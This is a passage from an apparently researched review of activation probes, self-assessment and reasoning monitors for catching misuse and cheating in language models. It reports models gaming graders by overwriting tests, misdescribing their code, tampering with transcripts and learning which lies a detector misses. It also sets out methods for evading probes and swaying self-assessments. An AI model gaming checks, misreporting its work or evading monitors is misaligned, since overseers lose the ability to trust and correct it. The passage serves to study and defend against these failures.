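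Smoothing scores over neighbouring tokens, as the selected Gemini probe does, removes most isolated spikes. Without smoothing, the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of a prompt, as it does with the number of steps in a task. If each token had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm and the tokens were independent, a harmless prompt of 100,000 tokens would set off the alarm 63 per cent of the time. Smoothing can't help with a report on a malware infection, where high-scoring tokens come in long runs.

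Cunningham and colleagues also added a question to the prompt and read a probe after it. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) similarly added an instruction to classify the user's message, and tested the probe on datasets it had not been trained on. The average AUROC rose by up to four points, depending on the model. On two of the three models, asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" worked as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", though the meaningful labels caught more at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. David and Fomin describe the gain as better ranking, not better calibration, so an operator who adopts the method still has to set a new threshold.

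The second stage made the largest difference in the opening example because it kept only 2 per cent of the false alarms, which is an optimistic figure. The false alarms that reach a second monitor are harmless exchanges that already resemble harmful ones, so they may well confuse another classifier too. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14 per cent of the legitimate security questions in the tests by Kramár and colleagues. If the second stage kept 14 per cent, 1,400 false alarms would remain instead of 200. An operator therefore has to measure the second stage's false positive rate on the first stage's alarms, because the rate on ordinary traffic will be much lower.

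Designers can also add a second stage to recover missed attacks, but this may increase false alarms. *CT0* (2026) describes a fast classifier that passes uncertain requests to a slower generative one. On a set of disguised requests, the combination raised detection from 88.9 to 94.4 per cent and the false positive rate from 6.7 to 14.8 per cent.

### Narrower concepts combined by rules

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, replaced the broad category of harm with 23 narrow concepts, which they call cognitive elements. Examples are "threaten", "taxation", "create content" and "personal information". Logical rules then combine them. The rule for tax scams is

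threaten AND taxation,

and the rule for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up information or clicking a harmful link, is

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information).

A question about a late tax return should activate "taxation" but not "threaten", so the first rule should not fire. A detector trained on whole tax-scam conversations might have learned to fire on the word "tax".

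To train the detector, Rozenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write 300 short examples of each concept. They then told the monitored model to revise each example while thinking about the concept, and recorded its activations as it wrote. A small neural network learned to identify the concepts from these activations. In use, it reads the conversation in segments of five tokens, and a rule fires once all the required concepts have appeared, even in different messages.

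The main test covered nine kinds of misuse, each with 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL flagged no more than 2 per cent of the harmless conversations in any category. A classifier trained on the activations for each kind of misuse as a whole flagged 7 per cent on average and 35 per cent for phishing. This is good evidence that using narrower concepts can reduce false alarms on such conversations, although GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations.

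GAVEL did less well on ordinary conversations, flagging 0.8 per cent of the everyday dialogues in the DialogueSum dataset and 8.8 per cent of the chats with an assistant in UltraChat. At the second rate, 10 million conversations would produce 880,000 alarms. The rules may explain part of this. The one for elections fires whenever the model creates content about electoral politics, which a company may want to prohibit but many people request innocently.

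Requiring two concepts reduces false alarms most when their errors are independent. If each appears wrongly in 5 per cent of harmless conversations, both appear in only 0.25 per cent. But related concepts tend to occur together, and a long conversation gives each more chances to appear. Requiring both also lowers the detection rate. If each appears in 95 per cent of harmful conversations, again independently, both appear in about 90 per cent.

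Even where GAVEL raises as many false alarms as a single probe, reviewers may be able to dismiss them faster, because they can see which concepts fired and on which words. An operator can also tighten a rule without retraining the detector. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reported in July that researchers were presenting the method at the Black Hat security conference. The article described GAVEL as still a research project and compared the plan for shared rules to Snort and YARA, whose rules security teams exchange to detect intrusions and malware.

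### Recalibration after updates

A threshold can become wrong when the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to the models after each of 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1 to 3 per cent of tests, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent.

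AUROC alone can make the damage look small. Across all the updates, harmfulness probes had a median loss of only 0.024 in AUROC, but their median loss in detection rate was 10 percentage points at a false positive rate of 1 per cent and almost 9 points at 5 per cent.

Fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal without erasing it. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 probes that had deteriorated enough to need it, but a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is a low standard for an alarm. The repair also doesn't guarantee that the old threshold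 still gives the old false positive rate, so the operator has to check that separately.

Changes in traffic can also raise the false alarm rate, even if the model stays the same. The best measurements of this come from monitors that don't use activations. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tests ways to detect groups of accounts that try to copy a model by collecting its answers. Thresholds set for a 1 per cent false alarm rate on early weeks of traffic produced false alarms on 12 per cent of later harmless weeks. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail based on text similarity raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration cases for either of two models. When the harmless requests followed new templates and drew on sources in new formats, it flagged 7.8 per cent of one model's replies and 35.9 per cent of the other's. Probes are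 probably affected too, because they also depend on the form of the text, as the Enron emails showed.

Where harm is rare, an operator can recalibrate the false positive rate with very little labelling. If one answered exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of recent answered exchanges is almost entirely harmless, and the operator can set the threshold at the score that only 0.1 per cent of them exceed. The sample should include many different users, because exchanges from the same person aren't independent. It should exclude refused requests because they could fill much of the top 0.1 per cent and push the threshold too high. The detection rate is harder to update because a random sample contains almost no harmful exchanges. The operator has to test the new threshold on known or specially written attacks, which may differ from those users are currently trying.

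## What happens when users or training work against the probe

People may lower a deployed probe's score, on purpose or by accident. A user can reword a prompt, an owner can fine-tune the model to comply, and a developer can train the model in a way that rewards low probe scores.

### Three kinds of pressure

A user can reword a prompt to search for a version that gets a useful answer while keeping the probe's score below the threshold. The model and the probe don't change during this search. The search fails if the model can't produce the answer without the activations that the probe detects. But Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that optimised inputs could defeat harmfulness probes while the model still complied. They concluded that a model can represent one concept through many patterns of activation.

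In the same study, ordinary jailbreaks were much less successful at evading the probes. Although the probes were trained without any jailbreaks, the better ones usually caught at least 90 per cent of them at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Probes applied to the model's reply did best. Jailbreaks copied from the internet are therefore a weak test of a probe, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods do little against attackers who adapt.

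When an owner fine-tunes a model to comply, the training makes helpful replies to harmful requests more likely and doesn't use the probe's score. The model only has to stop refusing when the harm signal is present, which probably takes a smaller change than losing the signal. Zhao and colleagues found that the signal barely changed. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) also started from models whose guardrails they had removed, and could still train probes to detect harmful replies.

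The signal might fade under longer fine-tuning, since nothing rewards the model for keeping it. It can also move away from the direction an old probe reads, as Duan found. Owners who run the model themselves can leave the probe out, so this problem matters mainly to companies that host models their customers have fine-tuned.

A developer can put the probe into training itself, with a reward such as

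R = R_task − λs,

where R_task is the reward for doing the task, s is the probe's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can earn more by giving up the bad behaviour. It can also find a version of the behaviour that the probe never detected, or change its activations so that the same text gets a lower score. The formula rewards all three equally, and the task may not need the harm signal at all. To give instructions, a model has to represent the steps, but it may not have to represent them as harmful.

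Training can work against the probe without anyone planning it, for example if a company retrains the model on the exchanges that set off its alarm. Gupta and Jenner found that models trained against some probe designs learned to evade them.

Their models also earned rewards for harmful replies. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied the more natural case in which the developer is trying to stop the behaviour. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's code overwrite the tests used to grade it. A probe trained on data from other tasks was used to penalise replies that looked like cheating. Most of the ten runs still ended in cheating. The model first learned cheats that the probe had missed from the start, and its activations changed only later,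 when cheating was already common.

To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues gave the same reply to the trained model and the original one, and compared the probe's scores:

drift = s(trained model) − s(original model).

If the probe scores a cheating reply 0.8 in the original model and 0.5 in the trained one, the drift is −0.3. The text is identical, so the difference must come from the activations. The average drift in these runs was −0.24. A developer who checked only the finished model could mistake this drift for the main cause of the failure, even though the cheating began with the probe's ordinary errors.

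### Better probes and retraining

Gupta and Jenner's results favour probes that score a reply by its most suspicious part. After training against a linear probe that averaged its token scores, models evaded it on 59 to 82 per cent of harmful prompts, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. When the probe used the highest token score instead, two of the three models evaded it on only 4 to 6 per cent. The third evaded it every time, but its replies had become useless. Attention probes missed no more than 2 per cent on any model.

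Wong and colleagues used a similar design, with attention and a maximum over tokens, and the model still learned to evade it. Their probe had been trained on other tasks, which may explain part of the difference. A probe trained on cheating from three earlier runs prevented cheating completely when they repeated those runs, with no drift. On seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training problems, it still suppressed cheating, but the drift was −0.32, meaning the probe had become less reliable. Few developers could afford to repeat a large training run just to get a probe that fits it.

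Retraining a probe on new failures is comparatively easy, because a linear probe can learn from a few hundred examples. Most of the work is in finding and labelling the failures and then resetting the threshold. Retraining should work well against a prompt that many users share, but it is much less effective against someone who keeps searching for new ways past the probe. Bailey and colleagues alternated between attacking a monitor and retraining it for more than 70 rounds, and the attacker could still get past the latest version. Some of their attackers had access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted service don't have, so this is a harsher test than most operators face.

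A new probe's training data must also include examples of the old probe's failures. Gupta and Jenner studied a model that evaded its probe only under certain conditions. When they trained a new probe on examples from that model without those conditions, it did only slightly better than the old one.

### More layers and a text classifier

There is only weak evidence that reading several layers makes a probe harder to avoid by forcing an attacker to make the activations look harmless in more places. Most of the monitors that Bailey and colleagues tested averaged scores from several layers, and optimised inputs defeated them too. Averaging lets low scores at some layers cancel a high score at another. Taking the highest score would avoid that, but it would give each harmless prompt more chances to set off a false alarm.

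A text classifier adds a more distinct kind of check. It doesn't read the monitored model's activations, so fine-tuning that model can't lower the classifier's score for a given text. Wong and colleagues compared probes with language models used as judges on two further tasks. In one, the model learned to agree with patients' wrong diagnoses. In the other, it learned to fill biographies with invented facts. After the researchers had improved both monitors and made the training problems easier, the reduction in bad behaviour, compared with unmonitored training, was as follows:

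| Task | Probe | Text judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis | 22.4 points | 23.2 points |
| Inventing biographical facts | 9 points | 86.2 points |

On the medical task, the probe reduced performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not reduce it. The biography probe did badly because it detected only about 30 per cent of the fabrications that emerged during training, compared with 68 per cent on its training data, so an operator relying on it alone would have missed most of them.

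Changes in wording can still fool both kinds of monitor. When Qwen3-4B learned to get cheating past one text judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. Adding a second text judge would therefore have helped less than its accuracy before training suggested. A probe and a text classifier probably share fewer weaknesses than two text judges do, but an operator would need to check this using attacks that have already got past one of them.

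### Tying the signal to the ability to answer

A harm signal would be hardest to remove if the model couldn't answer well without it. Bailey and colleagues found a similar case with SQL, a database language. When they optimised inputs to hide SQL writing from monitors, the model still wrote SQL but made more mistakes, so it apparently needed some of the activations the monitors used.

For harmful requests, this argument applies better to a probe that detects the subject than to one that detects the model's judgement that the request is harmful. A model can't give a good answer about toxic chemicals without representing the chemistry, but it might give one without representing the request as wrong. However, a subject probe also flags legitimate chemists, a problem Schwarz measured with matched requests. Rules that combine several narrow concepts, as GAVEL's do, might be a compromise.

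A developer could also try to train the model so that its answers to dangerous requests get worse whenever the harm signal is missing. Chua and colleagues tied the signal to refusal rather than ability, but an owner who trains the model to comply can break that link without making its answers worse. The main drawback of tying the signal to ability is probably that legitimate users might get worse answers too, because harmless requests on the same subjects also lack a strong harm signal. Bailey and colleagues explored a related method that trains the model itself to be easier to monitor.

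### The dispute over training on internal readings

Many safety researchers think developers should never use internal readings as a training signal. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two critics of the practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "The Most Forbidden Technique" because the developer loses the tool for revealing misbehaviour.

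Byrnes agrees with them about language models trained in the straightforward way, but describes a possible exception based on the human brain. On his account, people store beliefs and desires separately. Believing that a distant friend is suffering can trigger an innate reaction, which changes what a person wants without directly changing the belief. A reward based on reading the belief therefore puts no direct pressure on it to become unreadable. Byrnes adds that the reward could still reinforce a deceptive plan that happened not to trigger the reaction.

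Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a similar separation in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They trained Gemma-3-12B to correct or withdraw facts it had invented. Probes scored its corrections by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text, so the model in training could gain nothing by changing its own activations.

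Invented facts fell by 58 per cent when a second set of probes flagged doubtful claims and the best of 32 corrections was chosen for each. Only 10 points of this came from the model inventing less in the first place. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, and its results on most standard benchmarks hardly changed, though its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, although the researchers checked this on only one run. They conclude that in this case learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes, and that more training might change this.

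Freezing the copy isn't enough by itself, because a model can still learn wording that gets a low score. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a detector that read the original model's activations to help label training data. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful reply 1, and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model can't tell which ones, lying earns on average

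2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

This is less than 1 whenever t is above one third, so a detector that caught half of lies should have made honesty the better choice. But when t was below about 70 per cent, models that learned from their own attempts lied in more than 85 per cent of replies. They had evidently learned to distinguish the lies the detector missed from the ones it caught.

Wong and colleagues confirmed how much this matters by simulating monitors with random errors, which a model can't learn to exploit. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time did as well as the real monitors or better, even though the real ones had been at least as accurate before training.

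### When training led to honesty and when it led to hiding

Cundy and Gleave found three conditions that favoured honesty. The first was a better detector. The trained model lied in 8 per cent of its replies when the detector caught 95 per cent of lies, and in 93 per cent when it caught 57 per cent. The second was a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, which brought lying towards zero even when the detector caught only about 70 per cent of lies. The third was training on a fixed set of replies, which gave the model less chance to explore. This kept lying below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates, but training this way usually produces weaker models.

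No single size of probe penalty is safe everywhere. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, small penalties didn't reduce cheating, while larger ones reduced it but produced more drift. When the penalty was twice the reward for a correct answer and rose with the probe's score, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

Dropping flagged replies from training, instead of penalising them, prevented drift completely. The model still learned cheats that the probe missed, because those replies stayed in the training data. Dropping is therefore a better choice for a developer who wants to use the same probe later as an alarm, provided that something else catches the remaining cheats. Without any monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60 per cent on an easier set, where honest attempts earned a reward more often.

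In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B write several replies to toxic comments, ranked the replies by toxicity using either a text classifier or probes, and trained the model to prefer the least toxic reply over the most toxic one. They then tested two probes kept out of training and two new ones trained on the fine-tuned model.

| Ranking by | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
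|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, the model gave toxic replies 23 per cent of the time. Toxicity was easier to detect after training on the probes' rankings than after training on the text classifier's rankings, which didn't use the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model had to keep the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text to learn the probes' rankings. But they ran each version once and counted toxic replies on 100 prompts, so the versions differ by only a few toxic replies. They also used the same text classifier to count them, which favours the version trained on its rankings. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the original model on toxic comments, which raised its share of toxic replies to 38 per cent. When they added the probe's score directly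 to the training loss, the share still rose to 35 per cent, and the probes used in training became slightly less accurate.

These experiments concern cheating, lies, invented facts and toxic language. None involved training against a probe for harmful requests, so a developer can treat the conditions as hypotheses but would have to test them again for such a probe.

### Held-out probes and checks on behaviour

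Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitors out of training to check whether a model has adapted to the others. For example, if the score for bad behaviour from the probe used in training falls from 0.8 to 0.1 while a held-out probe still gives 0.8, the model has probably learned to avoid the training probe. If both scores fall, the evidence is less clear, because the behaviour may have stopped or the model may have learned something that defeats both probes.

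The second explanation is a real possibility, since Gupta and Jenner found that evasion could carry over to unseen probes of a similar design. A useful held-out probe should differ from the training probe in its data and design, and perhaps in the layer it reads. The developer also has to avoid using it to choose which model to release or which settings to try next, because repeated choices of this kind would turn it into another training target. Refitting the training probe every few hundred steps and continuing to penalise its score would probably be worse, because it would reward the model for making the behaviour undetectable to each new probe, and the held-out probes might fail too.

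Looking at the probe's scores can reveal more than counting its alarms. In one of Cundy and Gleave's lying models, almost all replies scored below the alarm threshold, but many scored well above honest replies. A lower threshold would have caught many of the lies but also caused more false alarms.

Even a probe score near zero doesn't show that training has worked. Zhou and Tao (2026) found this with Llama-3.1-8B in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. Their probe detected cheating on programming problems with an AUROC of 0.775 when it read the end of the code. During training, however, it read a token after an added question about whether the model had responded truthfully. Its score there was close to zero from the first recorded step, so the penalty based on that score had almost no effect. In all three runs, the model ended up passing the visible test and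 failing hidden ones on at least 95 per cent of problems.

Zhou and Tao also trained against two monitors that estimated how early the model settled on its answer. At the end of all six runs, the median monitor score was zero, but the share of cheating replies ranged from 9 to 94 per cent. Only the hidden tests, which the model had never trained on, showed which runs had gone wrong. For harmful requests, the equivalent is to have people or a separate grader judge a sample of the model's replies, including many that the probe didn't flag.

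## Comparisons with asking the model and reading its reasoning

An operator who wants to know what a model recognises can also just ask it. Anthropic has done this with Claude's conversations since June 2026, using a method it calls self-assessment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. After each reply, the system appends a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't see the instruction or the answer, and neither becomes part of the later conversation.

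The method takes little computation. While a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it can reuse them for later tokens. When Claude has finished a reply, these results are still in memory, so it only has to process the added instruction and write a few tokens. If a conversation has 4,000 tokens and the instruction and assessment together have 60, the model processes 1.5 per cent more tokens. On real traffic the extra computation was less than 2 per cent, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

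Cunningham and colleagues had already added a question to the prompt in much the same way, but they read the answer with a probe instead of having the model write it. Anthropic has since trained Claude to write the answer. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the company's safety rules to conversations and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for, among other things, flagging the right conversations, naming the right kind of harm and giving a priority close to the stronger model's.

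### What the assessments catch

At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier was itself a prompted language model, so these figures measure agreement between two models. Suppose the classifier flags 900 of 1,000 harmful conversations, and self-assessment flags 78 per cent of those 900, or 702. Self-assessment might also catch none, some or all of the 100 that the classifier missed, so its true detection rate could be between about 70 and 80 per cent.

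The quality of the assessments depends heavily on the model. 凤凰网 reports a comparison of four model sizes at the same false positive rate, in which the smallest caught about 16 per cent of violations and the largest 96 per cent. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, an earlier independent evaluation, describes misuse detection in general as a capability that improves as models become more powerful, and reports relatively good results from giving general-purpose models a basic prompt. It is much less clear whether probes improve with model size in the same way, because a larger model may represent harm better, but a linear probe still has to find that representation.

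Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data and then tested Claude on the missing category. Detection hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed between 80 and 90 per cent or higher. Probes can also generalise to some extent. Llorente-Saguer's harm direction worked on collections of prompts it had not been fitted on, so 凤凰网 overstates the contrast when it describes probes as able to recognise only labels fixed in advance. But a model that answers in words can draw on everything it has learned about fraud, whereas a probe is limited to the distinctions it learned from its training examples.

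Self-assessment is also easier to adjust because it uses written instructions. An administrator can note that a customer is authorised to look for flaws in a particular open-source system, and Claude then allows work on that system while still flagging attacks on anything else. Giving a probe the same information would mean retraining it or adding a separate rule. The harmless security questions in earlier tests lacked this kind of context.

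In the largest case that self-assessment has uncovered, a single customer using Claude through Anthropic's API had produced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic submitted evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, flags led the company to a group that was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to automate scams that begin by winning the victim's trust. The assessments also picked up attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train other models, and cases where Claude itself had done something its user hadn't authorised.

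The best argument for running self-assessment alongside other tools is that they had missed some of this misuse. This is weaker evidence of accuracy on a single conversation, because even a monitor that caught only 16 per cent of violations would have raised some 16,000 flags on the first account. Self-assessment's advantage over the other tools was probably that it covers every kind of harm, while a purpose-built classifier covers only the kinds its developers chose.

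Grouping flags by customer also makes a 1 per cent false positive rate tolerable. Anthropic collects the flags every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. If an ordinary customer has 20 conversations a day, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false flag, three or more will be falsely flagged on about one day in a thousand. A professional security tester's conversations all resemble each other, so their false flags would be far from independent.

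### Whether the judgement is independent

A self-assessment is an output, so it lacks the independence of a probe's score. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a small moderation model may understand less, but the jailbreak that worked on the main model has not also worked on it. Asking the same weights to review the exchange assumes that brief reflection is enough to undo the effect of the attacker's framing.

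Asking the model directly whether a request is harmful probably works against some attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal stays high under certain jailbreaks, so a model may well answer the question correctly even though it has just complied. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* calls this mismatch a lack of "metacognitive coherence" and suggests that simple additional checks could help the models that show it. If a disguise removes the signal altogether, asking is likely to fail for the same reason a probe does.

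But an attacker who knows that the model is asked a safety question after every reply can use the prompt to try to sway its written judgement, for example by saying that any later review should treat the exchange as an approved exercise. This text would also change the activations a probe reads, but the attacker would have no obvious way to tell which words lower the probe's score.

When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, it reduced attackers' success rate from 79 to 54 per cent, so about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked still did. 凤凰网 attributes this to feedback, since attackers learn from a block which prompt failed and keep trying. The attackers may also have been influencing the assessment, and the two figures don't show how much each cause contributed. Anthropic runs the system silently in the background, which removes the feedback but lets the harmful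 reply reach the user.

In self-assessment, Claude can reread the request in the conversation and judge it as it would judge a stranger's, so its answer need not be a report of what it noticed internally. In the terms of Anwar and colleagues, self-assessment of this kind is a text monitor that has the same weights as the monitored model and needs little extra computation to understand the conversation.

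The evidence that models can observe their own internal states is weak. Researchers have tested this by steering a model towards a concept and asking whether it notices anything. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated such experiments on a wide range of models and concluded that other factors explain much of what had looked like introspection. The models most likely to be able to introspect, if any can, are the leading companies' own, which outsiders can't test in this way.

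This matters mainly for judging the model's own conduct and hardly at all for judging users. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models as the models either filled in questionnaires about risk-taking or performed tasks that involved taking risks. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed behavior on the tasks. Changing how a model behaves may therefore leave its description of itself unchanged. That could help a monitor if the model still describes honestly what it should have done, but it could also leave the monitor with a false, reassuring report.

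peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives an example of the second problem. In tests that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 appeared so honest that its accounts of its solutions made the grader's few accusations look like errors. On a closer look, Fable had said that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference was material. peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, a model that misdescribes its code in a reply could do the same in an assessment a few tokens later. Rewarding a model for assessments that raise no alarm would make this worse, much as training against a probe does.

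### When the written reasoning leaves things out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a second language model can read it for signs of trouble. This method needs no access to activations, and a person can check the passage that caused the alarm. It misses whatever the model recognises but doesn't write down.

That gap seems to be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve problems without writing out its reasoning may still write down most of its plans, but monitors can rely less than before on hard tasks forcing it to do so. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve,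 evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, compared probes with monitors that read agents' written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing what the task's designer wanted, for instance by exploiting a bug in the grader. On three common agent benchmarks, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs by Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models.

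These rates are high partly because the definition of reward hacking is broad. Goodfire's examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution word for word from memory after being told to work it out. A run that counts as reward hacking may contain nothing like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

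To find an internal signal of cheating, the researchers subtracted averages over simple synthetic code examples, as others had done for harmfulness. The examples might pair a function that calculates its result with one that just returns the number the test expects. A direction found this way could easily pick up some quirk of the code, so they checked which passages of ordinary internet text activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests but not in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later in a nearly invisible signal.

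The two passages have little in common with a short piece of code except the idea of gaming a measure, which is decent evidence that the direction represents that idea. Both passages describe somebody else's cheating, so the direction also responds to cheating as a subject, which is a likely source of false alarms. An agent that reviews another agent's work for cheating, or writes a test to prevent it, might set off the alarm while doing its job.

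Goodfire reports that its probes caught cheating that chain-of-thought monitors had missed, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data. An agent that copies a published solution from memory can write a plausible derivation around it, and to catch this, a text monitor would have to recognise the solution itself. Some agents also try to tamper with their own transcripts, as models involved in the Hugging Face break-in did.

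The company also argues that probes are more practical at scale. An investigation of cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts. Even if each were only 2,000 tokens long, a language model would have to read almost a trillion tokens to judge them all. A probe adds almost no computation to a run in progress and can pause it before the agent finishes cheating. Developers could also use the probe's scores to find broken or impossible tasks and repair them before further training.

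### Why cheating is a different thing to recognise

A probe can check the prompt for a harmful request before the model does anything. But cheating happens during a run, often many steps in, so the probe has to read the agent's own activity to detect it. Small chances of a false alarm also add up over a run with hundreds of steps, as Gao's calculation showed for shorter tasks.

An outsider can usually tell from the text whether a request is harmful. But whether an agent knows that it is cheating may depend on how it arrived at its answer, and an agent can arrive at the same program in different ways. Activations contain information about how it did so that the program doesn't, although a monitor that could rerun the model could in principle get that information too.

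Developers also train models to refuse when they recognise a harmful request, so a probe for harm can end up detecting refusal. Models don't seem to have a comparable habit of stopping when they recognise that they are cheating, and a badly designed training task rewards them for cheating. A model also has more to gain from concealing its own cheating than from concealing its opinion of a user's request.

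Finally, cheating was common in these runs, whereas harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of bad cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good ones. If half of all runs involve cheating, nine in ten alarms are correct. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, only about one alarm in 11,000 is correct. A probe that helps greatly to clean up a training environment could therefore be useless for screening users. Goodfire's results support the wider claim that models can represent something as wrong, or at least as cheating, and do it anyway, but they include no detection rate that carries over to harmful requests.

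### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for one property, which its developer must choose beforehand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built at Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), that describes an activation in ordinary English instead. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. One receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation.

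Training rewards the pair when the recreated activation lies close to the original. If h is the original, ĥ the recreation and h̄ the average activation, the score is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". Always guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect recreation gives 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, and the recreations at 0.15 from the originals, the score is 0.7.

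Copies of a language model have never been given an activation in place of a word, so at first they write nonsense. The researchers therefore started by training them on summaries of the text that had produced each activation, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised these to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that its sentences are true, because the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores dropped only a little, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

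The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to damage the recreated activation more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to show whether a particular claim was true. All of these checks concern statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the text, but there is no such comparison for statements about what the model suspects or intends.

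Editing a description provides some evidence there. In one experiment, hidden instructions told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so it apparently changed what the model took the reward to be. The reply inversion task gave the same kind of evidence for harmfulness. A simpler experiment, which tried to change the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

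The closest thing to a detection test looks for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In one safety exercise, Opus 4.6 learned of an engineer's affair and could have used it for blackmail to avoid being replaced, but declined. It never questioned the scenario in its written reasoning, but the NLA's descriptions referred to a constructed situation meant to manipulate it. For larger samples, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the replies in each transcript and had the NLA describe them. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a separate grader found such a suspicion in any of the descriptions.

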